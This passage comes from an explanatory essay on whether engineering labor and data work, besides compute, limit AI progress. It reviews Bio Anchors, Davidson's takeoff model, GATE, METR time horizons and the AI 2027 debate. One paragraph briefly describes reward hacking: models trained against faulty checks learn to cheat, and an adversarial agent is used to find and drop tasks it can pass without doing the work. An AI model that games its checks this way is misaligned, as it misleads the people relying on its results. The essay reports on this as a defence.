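# Engineering labor and data work as limits on AI progress: a test of compute-based forecasts

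## What it takes to build an AI model, and what forecasts count

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program adjusts them until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. Building the most capable models, called frontier models, requires many specialized chips, large amounts of data and many skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

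People who forecast AI progress mostly track compute, the amount of calculation that chips do. They give much less attention to engineers and data workers. How much leaving these workers out distorts the forecasts is an open question, and answering it requires some background on how companies build AI models.

### From web pages to a working product

Most frontier companies publish little about their methods. Reflection AI, which lets anyone download its model's weights, publishes more. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers how the company built Beam, from raw web pages to the software that serves the model to users.

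Data work means collecting, filtering, writing and checking training data, and it starts with text. Reflection took in 245 billion web pages from a public crawl of the internet and from outside suppliers. Software extracted the text from each page and dropped exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. For the rest of the filtering, people had to work out what a good page was. Engineers found that the standard quality filters, at their usual settings, threw away good technical writing. On the mathematics, code and science pages that ended up in Beam's training data, those filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text. So the team wrote its own page parser, trained small programs to sort pages by subject, and gave each subject its own filters, with other AI models as judges.

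Reflection ran small experiments before training its final model, Beam. It trained a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses on any one piece of text. Beam has 23 billion active parameters and 501 billion in all. Anyone who wanted to change the recipe, for instance by using a new mixture of data, had to test the change on the ladder. The team then calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same result. A change scored 1.2 if the old recipe would have needed 20 percent more. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 percent as noise. These experiments required people to think of the changes, write the code and decide what to keep, as well as chips to run the training.

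Next comes pretraining, the long run in which the model learns to predict the data in the whole collection. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia chips. The chips do nearly all of the work at this stage, but people have to monitor them. The run broke down and recovered 103 times. Software usually restarted it within ten minutes, but a typical restart took about an hour including the slow return to full speed. Two people were on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts, and they kept a log of failures and fixes. Reflection credits a batch of engineering fixes with raising the share of time spent on useful training steps from 73 percent to 92 percent for the last fifth of the run. Engineering labor is all such human work on writing, integrating, testing and running the code and systems behind a model.

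A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet very good at doing jobs. Companies improve this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check or a grader scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. A task and its check make up an RL environment, and building environments also counts as data work. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own task-generating software, and kept nearly one million.

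Discarding flawed tasks matters because a model trained with a faulty check learns to cheat. AI systems did much of the inspection. Some judged whether the instructions were clear and the tests strict enough. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent tried to earn full marks without doing the work, and Reflection dropped every task where it succeeded. Human experts checked the AI judges, and the team revised the checks when it found new kinds of flaws.

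The biggest RL run then took four weeks on about 10,500 chips, roughly twice the chip-days of pretraining, and included more than 100 million attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this later training as highly labor-intensive and only moderately compute-intensive. The description of labor fits Beam better than the description of compute.

The last steps are testing the model and running it for users. Staff, outside firms and automated programs try to make the model behave harmfully, and evaluators test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers compress the model so that it runs faster and more cheaply, and connect it to a chat window, search tools and filters. After release, answering users takes up chips for as long as the product is in use.

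### What the forecasters' terms mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule, which Reflection AI also uses, is to count six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

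Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, AI-written training data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the split in computing operations may be less lopsided.

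The two kinds of compute can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the usual estimate, that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 of the same chips two years later.

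Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and growth in efficiency at about threefold, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. This figure indirectly includes labor, because researchers and engineers produce the efficiency gains. A forecaster who extends the threefold trend assumes that they will keep producing gains at that rate.

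Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. The researcher Tom Davidson measures it in a set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, as the time between AI that can automate 20 percent of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them, with each task weighted by its share of the 2022 economy. One limitation Davidson lists is that the approach "ignores data/environment".

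### Why forecasters count compute

Outsiders can measure training compute. They can calculate Beam's, for example, by multiplying two published numbers, but they have no similar way to calculate the person-months that went into the model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, had this problem when they tried to measure research labor at four AI companies. Their headcounts combined researchers and engineers with operations and product staff. Research compute was no easier to measure, so they had to assume that it stayed in a fixed ratio to training compute.

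Training compute has also grown steadily. In 2022 Epoch AI found that it had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and a 2024 update covering many more models found a similar rate of four- to fivefold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Extrapolating the 2022 trend would therefore have produced a good forecast. Very large data centers also take about two years to build, so some of the compute for the next few years is already visibly under construction.

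Capability has risen with training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models trained with more compute scored higher on two difficult tests. At Reflection, curves fitted to the small models on the ladder correctly predicted how well the full-sized Beam would predict text. This is why the best-known forecasts of this kind, the "Bio Anchors" report and Davidson's takeoff model, start from training compute.

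Training compute and test scores are less closely linked than a single curve suggests. Denain also found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, which reflects software progress. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 41 tests, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The new training method probably accounts for much of the difference, and people had to invent it and build the tasks for it.

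### Two tools for thinking about bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity holds back output even when the other inputs grow. The simplest way to reason about one comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 was asking how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction p of a job goes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

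A ten-week project might consist of five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five weeks, so speeding up half of a project can make the whole project at most twice as fast.

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed. In practice a team might work around it, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run and then running fewer. Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), a number for how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula that contains it is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With K for research compute and L for research labor, Whitfill and Wu use it in this form:

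F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the total research effort that the two inputs produce together, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 for the weight of compute. What matters most is σ. Start with one unit of compute and one of labor, weight them equally, and research effort is 1. Now multiply the labor by 100 and leave the compute alone:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after a 100-fold rise in labor |
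|---|---|
| Close to 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 |
| 2 | about 30 |

In the top row, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so more of one adds nothing without more of the other. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a job split in half, with the same ceiling of two. At σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which has no ceiling. Each doubling of labor then raises effort by the same factor, about 1.4 in this example, however scarce compute has become. Above 1, labor can largely substitute for compute. The value of σ for AI research is disputed, and Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

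Their model also includes a parallelization penalty, the loss from having more people work at the same time instead of giving fewer people more time. The pace of algorithmic improvement depends on research effort, F, raised to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times the research effort gives only ten times the pace.

### How a compute forecast could be wrong in both directions

Suppose that σ is low, people are the scarce input, and the number of chips grows faster each year than the number of skilled staff. Some of the new compute is then wasted on badly chosen experiments or on training data that nobody had time to check. Capability falls below the curve that a forecaster drew from compute, so the forecast date for a given level of AI is too early.

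Then AI learns to do the engineering and data work itself. Because it can run in many copies, labor soon stops being scarce, and companies start to get more out of compute they had been using poorly. Progress is now faster than the growth in compute would suggest, so the same forecast, which predicted steady progress, turns out too gradual.

Neither error necessarily occurs. Companies hired people while they bought chips, so the past trend already reflects any slowdown caused by a shortage of labor. The forecast is too early only if the shortage gets worse, either because larger systems need more work per unit of compute or because hiring slows. The later burst requires AI to take over nearly all of the scarce work, because whatever is left for people limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). It also requires that labor was the scarce input. If research compute was the limit, adding automated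 engineers would help little because they would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

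## The view that compute sets the pace

People who think compute sets the pace accept that AI companies need engineers and data workers. They claim that skilled people and good data tend to follow once money and chips are available, so the supply of compute determines when AI advances arrive.

The history of AI gives this view some support. Epoch AI points out that many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) cites two older arguments. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1976 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems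 of the day. At the rate chips were improving, closing that gap would take about 40 years, which put human-level vision at around 2016. That turned out to be about right, though it is a single success picked out with hindsight.

### How Bio Anchors gets a date

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known forecast built on this idea. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Bio Anchors first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then estimates when a developer could afford that compute.

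Nobody knows the first number, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. There are several ways to count the compute that went into "training" a brain, and they give wildly different answers. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists these central estimates and weights:

| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
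| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
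| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty. For the neural network anchors, the formula is

training compute = F × H × KP^α

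F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain. H is the horizon in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. A model of that size needs KP^α horizons' worth of data, where K and α come from theory and experiments on how data needs grow with model size.

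In the second half of the report, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The starting point for 2025 was a $1 billion run at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

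The short-horizon anchor, for example, requires 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls to 2.5 × 10³¹ by 2025, still about 60,000 times more than the largest training run. The three trends together shrink that gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the compute becomes affordable around 2037. The long-horizon anchor requires 100,000 times as much, and the same arithmetic gives 2050 even without the ceiling on spending. Cotra did this calculation for the whole range of requirements and got about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

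The formula includes data only as an amount for the chips to process. On the short-horizon anchor, 10³² operations at 10¹⁶ per subjective second come to about 300 million years of experience. The formula counts the compute needed to process that experience but has no term for the people who would collect and filter the data or build the tasks. Cotra knew that such work exists, and describes how a company might automate customer service calls by training a model on internet text, training it further on transcripts of recorded calls, and then improving it with ratings from supervisors or customers. Someone has to obtain the transcripts and collect the ratings, but the calculation counts only the computing time for these steps.

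Research labor has no term of its own either. In the model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate, regardless of who works on them. Bio Anchors therefore calculates the year in which a developer could pay for the compute. The AI arrives that year only if the staff and data are ready by then. Cotra did not treat the two dates as the same. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably find routes that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

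### Labor inside Davidson's model

Three years later, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's compute requirements and added a model of an economy in which people and AI systems do the research. The main question became takeoff speed, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

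The answer is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, and effective compute is the product of software quality, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run.

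Davidson began with a simple version in which companies use their AI only for demonstrations, so people do all the research. Effective compute for the largest training run then grows about threefold a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful version, with additional bottlenecks but still no help from AI, gives 12 years.

Davidson's full model also has AI do some of the research. It divides software and hardware research into many cognitive tasks and combines them with a CES function, the elasticity-of-substitution formula introduced earlier. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks and people move to the rest. The remaining tasks limit total research output, but research still speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. This feedback loop shortens takeoff from 12 years to five.

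Davidson also ran the model many times with randomly drawn values, because most of the inputs are uncertain. The median was about three years. It was lower than five partly because the draws excluded some of the largest gaps, and partly because they allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The result was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors.

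Davidson's model includes labor, and letting AI replace researchers in it cuts the best-guess takeoff time by more than half. The criticism that compute-based forecasts ignore the people doing the work therefore applies to Bio Anchors but not to Davidson's model.

The model also contains a parallelization penalty, with an exponent λ of 0.7, so ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast. If λ were 0.1, they would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and adding people would barely help. That value falls within Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 estimates for machine learning research, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

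Anyone can change this setting in Davidson's public model. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, with the other parameters at their best guesses, moves full automation from 2040 to 2045. The same change adds about two years under aggressive settings, which otherwise give a date of 2027, and more than five under conservative ones. The length of takeoff need not change by the same amount. Five years is a modest delay for such a drastic assumption. Effective compute keeps growing even when extra researchers achieve very little, because chips keep getting cheaper and companies keep spending more on training.

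It is also unclear when the penalty should apply. If AI takes over the coding and the same researchers finish their projects twice as fast, the number of people working in parallel has not changed, so treating the speedup as a doubling of the workforce would understate the gain.

Davidson's model omits data, RL environments, and the time between developing an AI system and putting it to use. It also omits some engineering work in two less obvious ways. First, its compute requirement is the amount that would be needed if experts in 2020 had two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design the training run. Second, it counts a task as automatable once AI can "readily" perform it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines this to mean that organizations could do the necessary engineering and reorganization within a year, and would profit from doing so. A company might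 therefore have ten months of integration work left on a task that the model already counts as automatable.

If the integration work takes about as long at 20 percent as at 100 percent, it delays both milestones equally and takeoff still lasts three years. Preparing training runs is a bigger problem for the model, because that work could get harder as the systems get larger. The model also combines everything that does count as research into one total. Spending on a new training method and spending on repairing a data pipeline are both "software R&D", so the model cannot show a shortage of one kind of worker. Davidson made some allowance for delays by judgment. Davidson's personal forecast, published with the model's output, has the same median of three years but gives a 10 percent chance of a takeoff longer than 20 years.

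### Hiring people and waiting for chips

A forecaster who counts compute needs some reason to think that a shortage of people will not get worse as the number of chips grows. The usual reason is that money buys labor fairly quickly, while chips take years whatever a company is willing to pay. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, has this difference in its equations. For software research, the equation is

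growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the current efficiency of the software and I is the money spent on software research. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ determines how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and λ again sets the return to doing more research in parallel. If spending doubles, the pace immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, because the model includes no delay for hiring new researchers or for them to learn the codebase.

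Chips are different because, in *GATE*, each additional unit of compute costs more the faster the world tries to add it. The cost formula has an exponent, which Erdil and colleagues set above 2. If the exponent is 3 and the formula's other constant is 1, doubling the stock of compute in a year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price per unit, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. Those settings are only an illustration, but real limits on supply make the cost rise. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and the makers of its specialized equipment cannot expand quickly either. About 30 percent of the existing stock of compute also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

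Erdil and colleagues count research money instead of researchers because this avoids tracking human and AI labor separately, and because headcount will matter less as AI does more of the research. They suggest that anyone who thinks people are the bottleneck use a lower λ. This is only a partial fix, because a lower λ makes extra spending less productive by the same rule in every year. It cannot represent a shortage that worsens for a few years and then disappears once AI can do the work. Such a shortage would make a compute forecast wrong first in one direction and then in the other.

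The argument is weaker for data. Companies do buy some of their data, as Reflection AI did when it got web pages and RL tasks from outside suppliers, but that doesn't show they can buy enough good data to keep up with their chips. *GATE* leaves data out, and Erdil and colleagues warn that this could make the model's dates for automation too early, especially for work where the data has to come from physical experiments.

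The purest version of the compute view leaves out labor. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to predict AI models' time horizons, a measure from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need to do them. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

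In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is research compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. There is no term for people. If research compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so a tenfold rise in research compute would come with roughly a ninefold gain in efficiency. Because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over the period, Whitfill and colleagues derive that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizon would too.

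They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within the families. They do not regard this result as decisive, and it supports only the link between training compute and time horizon. Because the algorithms were held fixed, the test cannot show whether people or research compute produce better algorithms.

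OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If it does, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggests. For 80 percent reliability on tasks of the same length, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out labor is contestable, and in an appendix they add it using a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes a disputed elasticity of substitution. They give labor two-thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without labor. They add that labor and compute depend on the same investment, so the two would probably slow together.

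This is a good argument for ignoring labor as long as hiring continues much as before. Labor makes little difference to the result only because staff numbers grew slowly compared with compute. It carries two-thirds of the weight, so a sudden increase in labor would greatly speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their main model holds only until AI-driven software progress starts to accelerate on its own.

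### The forecasting record

So far, advances in AI have mostly come earlier than compute-based forecasts predicted. If those forecasts left out a serious bottleneck, the advances should be coming later than predicted.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters did well on spending and the price of compute. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting improvement of about 30 percent a year when the actual rate was about 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, much faster than either had assumed. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moved to 2030. Similarly, the date in the short-horizon example above moves from 2037 to 2029 if the compute requirement falls threefold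 a year from 2020 onward.

Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers could not work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that nobody had yet trained. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra had warned in 2020 that this estimate was the least researched part of the forecast.

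Cotra's more recent predictions were also too cautious. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

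All this counts somewhat against a severe and worsening shortage of labor or data, which should have led to disappointing progress. There has been little sign of that. But the 2026 forecasts extended a trend in time horizons and did not use a model of compute, so they are a poor test of such a model. The time horizon measurements were also very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. And METR's tasks are separate pieces of software work, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to run a large engineering project or build a training set.

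The two older forecasts in the longer record are only partly independent, because Davidson reused Cotra's compute requirements. Nobody can yet check the date that matters most, because full automation has not happened. Both forecasts underestimated algorithmic progress, the part of effective compute that researchers and engineers produce. People with growing amounts of research compute achieved more than Cotra and Davidson expected, but this does not show how much more they would have achieved with additional staff or better data.

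One large error can also hide a smaller one. In the short-horizon example, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress makes the forecast date eight years earlier. If a shortage of engineers also caused a three-year delay, the original forecast would still be five years too late, and the record would look much as it does now.

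## The view that engineering and data work set the pace

The opposing view is that chips are less scarce than the people who can use them well. If so, a company that doubled its computing power and kept the same staff would gain little, because people would still have to plan the work, fit the pieces together, find the bugs and build the training data.

People who hold this view often treat two claims as one. The first is that labor limits progress today, so companies would advance faster with the same chips and more good engineers and data workers. The second is that labor will keep limiting progress because AI will be slow to take over the work. The first could be true even if the second is false. Most of the published arguments concern the second, and many respond to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

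### Small tasks and large projects

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* is a blog essay from late 2025 by an engineer who helped create Google Docs. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software engineering is fully automated only when AI can run projects of 100 person-years or more, because important software is usually that large.
2. Projects of that size require skills that small projects neither need nor teach.
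3. The usual measurements of AI cover small, self-contained tasks.
4. AI can therefore do very well on those measurements while people still have to run the large projects.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about skills, and the evidence for that claim comes mainly from the author's own career. In 2005, three people built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. The author later founded Scalyr, where dozens of engineers spent ten years on software for analyzing computer logs.

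Scalyr's product ran on thousands of servers, too many for engineers to fix faults one at a time. They had to look for patterns and find single changes that would remove a whole category of faults. When the largest customer left, the company took months to choose a new direction and years to carry out the plan, working in steps small enough for the team to handle and testing the riskiest assumptions early. The author thinks the habits that built Writely would often have got in the way.

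Large projects also depend on what people learn along the way. An engineer who finishes one piece understands the rest of the code better and may have noticed something that later changes the whole plan. An AI agent whose memory is wiped after each piece loses all that. Errors also add up. If a project has 20 pieces, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and nobody checks them, the whole project has only a 36 percent chance of working. Coordination adds more work, as in Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

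There is some evidence that AI development is becoming more like Scalyr. The author quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models. Lambert recalls that around the launch of ChatGPT, one or two people could manage the two or three stages of training that follow pretraining. By 2025, teams were coordinating many data and algorithm projects for a few models a year, and much of his job was predicting obstacles before they held up the work. This is one person's account, but it supports the claim that labor limits progress today.

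A reader who does language-model research objected to the 100-person-year threshold. In that reader's experience, the average research project takes three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate medium-sized projects, which two or three researchers now do in three to six months.

The date depends on the threshold. The author's rough forecast used METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours, 16 doublings short of 100 person-years. If the horizon doubled every seven months, AI would reach 100 person-years in early 2035 and would need a few more years to become reliable. If it doubled every four months, AI would reach 100 person-years in the early 2030s.

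Progress since then has been faster than either assumption. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that pace, going from 40 hours to 100 person-years would take about 12 doublings, until the middle of 2030. The reader's medium-sized project would take five or six doublings, until 2028, so the disagreement about project size changes the forecast by about two years.

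Both dates assume that the trend continues into much larger projects, which the author doubts. So far the trend has sped up as tasks got longer. These longer tasks are also more than bundles of short ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task, because many people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

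But METR's tasks are still much tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

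Tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to reconstruct the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's capability index.

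If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the tests, at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the 2028 and 2030 dates are much too early.

### The slowest part of AI research

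Another argument concerns the variety of work in AI development. The authors of AI 2027 estimated that human researchers, without AI tools or more compute, would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. They then assumed that AI would speed up the work, by factors of 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000 as it passed a series of milestones. A critic replied with an argument based on Amdahl's law:

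1. Building better models involves many activities besides designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.
2. AI will become good at some of these activities long before others.
3. The activities that AI cannot speed up limit the speedup of the whole.
4. Very large speedups therefore have to wait until AI can do nearly everything.

Step 3 is arithmetic. A 25-fold speedup is possible only if no more than 4 percent of the work stays at its old pace. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05 percent. The critic gave the example of 200 activities, ten of which AI does no better than people. If each of those ten makes up at least 0.1 percent of the work, the whole process can go at most 100 times faster. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on step 2, the claim that AI's abilities will be uneven.

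AI 2027 had already answered a simpler version of this objection. It argued that even if writing the code for experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up, progress could still more than double if AI chooses much better experiments. The critic accepted that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but thought that AI development has too many separate parts for one to make up for all the others.

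Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not help write AI 2027, gave a better reply. Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and in many copies. If an AI were stuck on some essential activity, it would not have reached the milestone. If it were only as good as people at that activity but worked 30 times as fast, the activity would still go 30 times faster.

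The critic conceded the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, having thought the milestone covered only the work of people with the job title "AI researcher". Under the broader definition, once AI reaches each milestone, Amdahl's law no longer limits progress in the way the critic had claimed. But the critic added that these milestones might take longer to reach.

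This moves the bottleneck earlier in the forecast. AI 2027's first major milestone is a "superhuman coder", which has to outperform every research engineer at every engineering task. People have to build it with help from AI that still has gaps. Even AI 2027's forecasters were very uncertain about when that would happen. Their median dates were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of the three ranges extended past 2050.

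The definitions also leave a gap around data work. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, wanted to treat data collection separately from the activities the AI researcher takes over. The reply about definitions therefore works for research and engineering, but it does not show that AI will remove a bottleneck in data. The critic complained that nobody had published a full list of what goes into building a model. Reflection AI's report on Beam has since come close to such a list for one company, and much of the work it covers is data work.

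Another commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 researchers and engineers, all of them average for the industry and thinking 100 times more slowly. The commenter argued that this company would presumably fall far behind, so one with more, better and faster researchers should pull far ahead. The critic found this helpful but still suspected that other activities would limit progress. It remained unclear how quickly AI would improve at messy work, where success is hard to check.

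METR has since tested some work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

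These results support the claim about unevenness, since the same update found that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential. They also matter for data work, because designing an evaluation is much like designing an RL environment. Reflection still needed human experts to check its AI judges. If AI remains bad at deciding what is worth testing, companies will still need people to do it.

### Training examples for projects that take months

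A third argument, also from 2025, holds that AI cannot learn to do long projects without a kind of training data that barely exists:

1. A superhuman coder has to handle projects that take about six months.
2. Such a project involves at least a million tokens of code, results, error reports and feedback, and the AI has to find what matters in all this.
3. To learn how, it needs to train on records of whole projects, including the false starts and corrections.
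4. Almost no such records are public, and AI cannot write good ones because it cannot yet do the work.
5. People therefore have to make the records, which is slow and expensive.

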